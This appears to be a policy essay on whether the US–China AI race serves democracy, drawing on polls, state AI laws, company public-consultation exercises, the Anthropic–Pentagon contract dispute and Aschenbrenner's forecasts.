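The claim that China is racing can be a self-fulfilling prophecy only if China wasn't already racing when Americans began to make it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper on the rhetoric of the AI race, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, addresses whether it was. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

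In their Wire China article, he and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close, that the country's top leaders hadn't made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Beijing mainly wanted companies to adopt AI so that the economy could move beyond low-cost exports. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that the five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't centralised computing power, which a serious state effort would require. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised far less than OpenAI, at around $2 billion compared with $13 billion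 from Microsoft alone.

Transformer also traces some of the alarm to Altman, who told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

This evidence covers the Chinese government better than Chinese companies, and it is becoming dated. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that officials in September were still focused on widespread domestic use that they could monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes developers competing on other kinds of progress, driven by industry constraints as well as Beijing's priorities. But *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to catch up on AI that improves itself. *Trump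 on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though it didn't call for slowing down.

Aschenbrenner predicted that the Party would come to take AGI seriously, so its lack of interest in 2025 doesn't prove him wrong. Critics can answer that years of American race talk may have helped to draw the Party's attention to AGI. On the public record, Chinese companies are competing hard, but the state has no crash programme for superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that the race to AGI was really between American companies. To the extent that this is still true, Congress could slow all the leading companies with one law and no treaty, so it would be odd to tell voters that they have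 no choice.

Rendall and colleagues use the same evidence for a different purpose. They fear that racing could start a war, let a rival overtake the United States, or cause humanity to lose control of AI. They also say that racing leads to secrecy, which makes public debate harder, but their main objection, like Tegmark's, would apply even if the public had chosen to race.

### What the companies have asked the public

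Truthdig writes that "not once" have OpenAI and Anthropic asked people whether they want chatbots. The companies have asked the public other things, however.

In May 2023 OpenAI launched a program called Democratic Inputs to AI. It offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public set rules for AI systems, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI suggested questions such as how a chatbot should handle criticism of public figures, but said it would not be bound by the results. In January 2024 it announced a team to continue the work, and in 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave and revised some of its rules.

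Anthropic ran its own exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project in 2023. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be roughly representative, went online to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's. Their list and the company's overlapped by about half. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded some statements and trained a research model on the result. That model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own list, and was about as capable. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the principles was also used to train a model that Anthropic released.

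Masley doubts that exercises like this improve models. He says an AI that matched the median American would be unsure about evolution. The lower bias in Anthropic's trial is some evidence against him, although the company edited the principles first.

The critics object more to the public's lack of power in these exercises than to how well OpenAI and Anthropic ran them. They argue that a public has decided something only if its answer constrains the people in charge and the question was worth deciding. The companies chose the questions and kept the right to ignore the answers. They asked how a chatbot should behave, but not whether to build its successors or how quickly. By the critics' standard, the exercises were consultations rather than public decisions.

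Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for judging such claims, the Democracy Levels, which measures how much power a "unilateral authority", such as a company, has handed to a democratic process. The right-hand column shows how each level applies to Anthropic's constitution.

| Level | Who decides | For a chatbot's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The authority decides alone. | Anthropic's staff write it. |
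| L1 | A democratic process informs the authority, which sets the question and interprets the answer. | The public proposes principles and Anthropic uses what it likes. |
| L2 | The process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules set beforehand. | The public's text goes into training unless Anthropic invokes those rules. |
| L3 | The process makes a binding decision, within its remit and where feasible. | Anthropic must train on the public's text. |
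| L4 | The authority commits in advance to start a binding process whenever a given condition arises. | Every new model triggers a fresh public decision. |
| L5 | A democratic system with checks and balances also decides when and how to hold such processes. | Public bodies control the whole procedure for revising the constitution. |

Ovadya and colleagues say that Collective Constitutional AI was arguably a step from L0 to L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set its rules in advance for editing and rejecting principles, and L3 if it had promised to adopt the result. They also warn against moving up the levels too quickly, since a badly informed or unrepresentative process could bind everyone to a poor decision. A high level doesn't guarantee democracy. Meta's Oversight Board makes L4 decisions about individual posts, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public.

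### Publics that last

Both companies drew on a tradition that favours mini-publics. These are groups of citizens, ideally picked at random to mirror the population, who deliberate on a question, report their conclusions and disband. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that this is a poor model for democracy as a whole, because it tries to have "democracy without politics". People form their views in groups, and they accept defeats and compromises because they expect to meet the same opponents again. Parties, unions, churches and movements can keep people engaged in this way for years. Following the philosopher John Dewey, Farrell and Han say a public forms when people affected by a problem recognise it and act on it together.

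One of their examples is the algorithm that allocates donor kidneys in the United States. When transplant officials set out to change it, doctors and scientists at first dominated the discussion. Patients and donor families then pushed their way in, with different ideas about what was fair, and after a decade the groups reached a compromise that most could accept. Their other example is ISAIAH, a multi-faith organisation in Minnesota that brings together Muslim centres, churches, rural groups and about 500 childcare centres. In 2023 it belonged to a coalition that won a large package of social legislation even though its allies had only a one-seat majority in the state senate.

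If a legislature goes back on a deal with an organised group such as ISAIAH, the group's members will notice and can retaliate. The 1,000 participants in Anthropic's online exercise had no organisation to complain through. By this standard, a union bargaining over automation or a town resisting a data centre is closer to real democracy than a company survey is. But organised groups can also mistreat their neighbours, as Masley's mosque example shows.

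The kidney case also supports the objection that deliberation is too slow, because ten years is a very long time in AI. Ovadya and colleagues answer that democratic processes needn't be slow if someone invests in better ones, and that using them demonstrates the values a democratic lead is supposed to protect. The first answer works better for mini-publics, which can finish in weeks, than for the lasting coalitions that Farrell and Han prefer. How much delay matters also depends on whether a rival is close behind, and so on the earlier question about China.

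Others would leave these decisions to governments. Ovadya and colleagues reply that companies know more about their systems and can act faster, and that some governments aren't democratic. But a company can also lose interest, and it can close a board it created more easily than it could dissolve Congress. Google once set up an outside ethics board with nine members and no legal power to block a technology. Masley quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI lab DeepMind, recalled that the board took two years to arrange and fell apart within a week of its announcement, after protests over a conservative member. Google's managers then asked why they should bother.

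Ovadya and colleagues don't prescribe which decisions the public should make, but they think the case for a public decision is strongest when it imposes costs on outsiders, those people can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the trouble. Building superintelligence meets all three conditions as the companies themselves describe it. A legislature could address the problem of speed by borrowing from L4 and passing a law now that requires a public decision before any company trains a system beyond a stated level of capability.

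## Where the two sides disagree and what the record shows

Advocates of an AI race with authoritarian states and their critics disagree on three points: whether voters would choose the race if asked, whether the people who invoke it accept what legislatures decide, and who speaks for the public when an elected government and a company want different things.

### Would voters choose the race?

Pollsters have asked Americans several times since 2025 to choose between caution and speed in AI development. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey that asked people to weigh safety rules against speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that gave staying ahead of China as the reason to hurry. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz) reports a Change Research poll in which stricter rules might make America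 lose its lead. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) asked about slower development without naming a rival.

| Poll | Date and sample | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | Spring 2025, US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure |
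| Fox News (Balara) | 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the US, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Change Research (Swartz) | 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if China may take the lead, or no stricter rules | A majority for stricter rules |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026, US adults | Support or oppose making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

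The Change Research question is the best test of the four because it states the drawback of regulation that race advocates warn about. The Fox question gives a reason for speed, but few people will say they oppose managing risks. Gallup asked about keeping rules without specifying any. All four results point the same way, and in the Change Research poll, more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even though they were the most sceptical group.

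Americans also want their country to be ahead. In the Gallup survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, based on 2,000 people, concluded that the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a similar 77 per cent of 3,488 respondents called American leadership at least somewhat important, though only 43 per cent called it extremely or very important. Most people seem to want the lead and to be willing to risk some of it for safety. Only 12 per cent of Pew's respondents thought the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36 per cent thought China was ahead.

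Poll answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In a poll from 2024 or earlier by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, support for the fastest possible development rose by 14 points, to 33 per cent, after people considered the prospect of China leading in AI. Half still wanted limits, so the China argument persuaded some people but did not produce a majority for the fastest development.

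The options a survey offers matter at least as much. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. When the only alternative was no regulation, voters preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's by 63 per cent to 17. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, they preferred the standards by 66 to 21. The same survey can therefore be quoted for or against a ban. Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78 to 8, but the question described the standards as preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, which makes them hard to reject. The respondents also came from panels that people choose to join, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

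These polls weaken the claim that the public supports the race, but they don't show what voters would say if they accepted Aschenbrenner's premises. "Falling behind China" could mean losing sales or living under a permanent dictatorship, and a voter could accept the first but not the second. A fair question would have to describe both the danger of dictatorship and the danger that the winner loses control of its AI. On loss of control, 82 per cent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it.

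The polls also don't support Truthdig's call for an end to research into more capable systems. Given the choice, most voters in June wanted rules. Opinion may have hardened by late September, when a Quinnipiac University Poll found that 30 per cent wanted to stop the development of powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47 per cent wanted to slow it down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of 2,140 adults surveyed that month said AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent said too slowly. The Associated Press's story on that survey, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), adds that about 8 in 10 thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

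Voters are much less sure who should act for them. Fox's respondents split between the tech industry (28 per cent), state governments (26 per cent) and Congress (24 per cent), with 11 per cent for the president. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) gave the Democrats a lead of 42 to 29 on handling AI, but Labow reports that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent said neither party could do a good job. Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only when people volunteered it, which probably explains much of the gap. Since 71 per cent of Quinnipiac's registered voters said they preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails, a politician could win votes by promising caution, but neither party is clearly the more trusted on AI yet.

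### What the companies did when legislatures acted

State legislatures acted before Congress. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before he signed it, though it said it would have preferred a federal law. In an August letter, OpenAI had asked Newsom to have California treat a company as compliant if it had signed up to federal or European safety arrangements. OpenAI cited the AI race in support, comparing state rules on AI to rules that might have held back California's aerospace industry during the Space Race. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards harmony with federal rules.

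New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both companies spoke well of the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul had brought closer to California's law. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

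Neither company gave up much by supporting these laws. The laws mostly require disclosure, and the leading labs already published their own safety frameworks. None of the laws limits how capable a system may be or how quickly a company may build it. California's earlier SB 1047 would have imposed heavier duties, including liability for catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it in 2024, partly on grounds of national competitiveness. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

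The China argument has been used mostly in Washington, to support attempts to override state laws. According to Swartz, President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, have argued that regulation could make America lose its technological lead. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then failed to get a similar measure into the annual defence bill. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His stated reason was that American companies must be free of burdensome rules to win.

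In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules in the same submission that warned of a defeat for "democratic AI". Amodei opposed the moratorium on state rules in the New York Times that June, calling it too blunt, and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. His position counts against the view that talk of a race is always an excuse for avoiding regulation, because he believes in the race at least as firmly as Altman does.

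A federal law that replaces fifty state laws is not undemocratic, since Congress is elected too, but the proposals would have removed state rules without putting comparable federal ones in their place. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16 per cent of voters would bar states from regulating AI, while 50 per cent would let them regulate until Congress acts and 20 per cent would let them do so indefinitely.

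People at both companies have also tried to influence who is elected to legislatures. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). Its other main backer was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The group said that laws like his threatened American competitiveness. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act, while its president helped pay for the campaign against Bores. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million of company money to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

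All of this is legal, and neither company has refused to obey a law. But spending on that scale weakens the reply that voters can always regulate AI through their representatives, whichever side the money supports. Anthropic may have spent its millions in ways closer to what people tell pollsters they want, but the public didn't choose how it spent them.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It hasn't become law, and in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

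People who say that democracies cannot slow down may mean that legislatures will never vote to do so, or that a country that slowed down would lose to China. The bill tests only the first claim. Its failure so far shows that Congress has been unwilling to stop, not that it is unable to. Congress may not be defying the public by leaving the bill alone, since a ban fared badly against mandatory standards in June. Only a law that took effect would show whether China would race ahead or slow down too.

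### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The roles were reversed in the Pentagon dispute, where a company wanted limits and an elected government didn't. Claude, Anthropic's model, was already running on the military's classified networks under a contract that ruled out some uses. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to nearly everything but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February Hegseth gave the company a few days to agree. He threatened to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act or to name it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage.

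Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. His case against autonomous weapons was largely practical: today's models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. On surveillance he repeated that the law lags behind AI, this time citing data the government is already allowed to buy. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

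The Pentagon said it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but it objected to letting a contractor decide these matters. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, writing that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the people he appoints. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day.

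That night Altman announced that OpenAI would supply the classified networks. He said his agreement contained the same two principles, but it also allowed all lawful uses. After criticism, OpenAI added clearer language against domestic surveillance. Asked who should decide, Altman said he was terrified of a world in which AI companies act as if they had more power than the government, and would be just as frightened if the government decided mass domestic surveillance was acceptable. He also called the designation of Anthropic a bad decision and asked the Pentagon to offer every company the terms it had given OpenAI.

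The government has a good democratic case. Voters elected the president and the Senate confirmed the defence secretary, but nobody elected Amodei. Anyone who objects to AI companies settling public questions in private can't easily approve when one of them settles a question about weapons. A future company might also refuse something the public badly needs, such as help defending an ally.

The case for Anthropic starts with its decision not to sell something. Its refusal didn't stop the government from doing anything, since the government had a contract with OpenAI within hours. No statute required Anthropic to supply AI for these purposes, and Congress hadn't debated them. The executive branch is also only one part of an elected government, and limits on surveillance exist because elected officials may still turn their powers on the public. On this reading, Anthropic acted roughly as conscientious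 officers do when they refuse an order, a check that both Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear AI will remove.

The refusal seems easier to defend than the punishment. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere. If it may also label the supplier a security risk, companies will learn not to object. Anthropic sued in two courts in March 2026. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking publicly about the dispute. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the case. The two rulings kept Anthropic out of Defense Department contracts but let it keep working with other agencies.

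Judging by the polls, neither party has much claim to speak for the public. In September, 74 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Congress could have settled the substance of the dispute by passing a law on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Such a law would have bound the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, while Anthropic's contract could protect Americans only from surveillance that used Claude.

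### Aschenbrenner's political forecasts

Aschenbrenner expected governments to take over these decisions, and democracies to do so together. A coalition of sorts appeared in December 2025, when the State Department launched Pax Silica, an agreement among partner countries to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first to take part. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, so not all of its members are democracies. Unlike the Quebec Agreement, which pooled work on the atomic bomb, Pax Silica doesn't pool work on superintelligence.

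His prediction about export controls was less accurate. He expected Washington to tighten them as it came to take superintelligence seriously. The Trump administration withdrew Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports in May 2025, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a much stronger chip than the rules had allowed, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Trump's voters did not demand these changes. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72 per cent of Republicans supported controls on exporting AI software and hardware to adversaries, compared with 61 per cent of Democrats.

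Congress hasn't appropriated the trillions of dollars that Aschenbrenner foresaw for The Project. Private investors and the companies have paid for most of the data centres, and the labs remain competitors. The date he gave for their merger hasn't arrived, so he may still be right. For now, legislators have less control over the programme than he expected, because they don't fund it and so can't threaten to withhold money.
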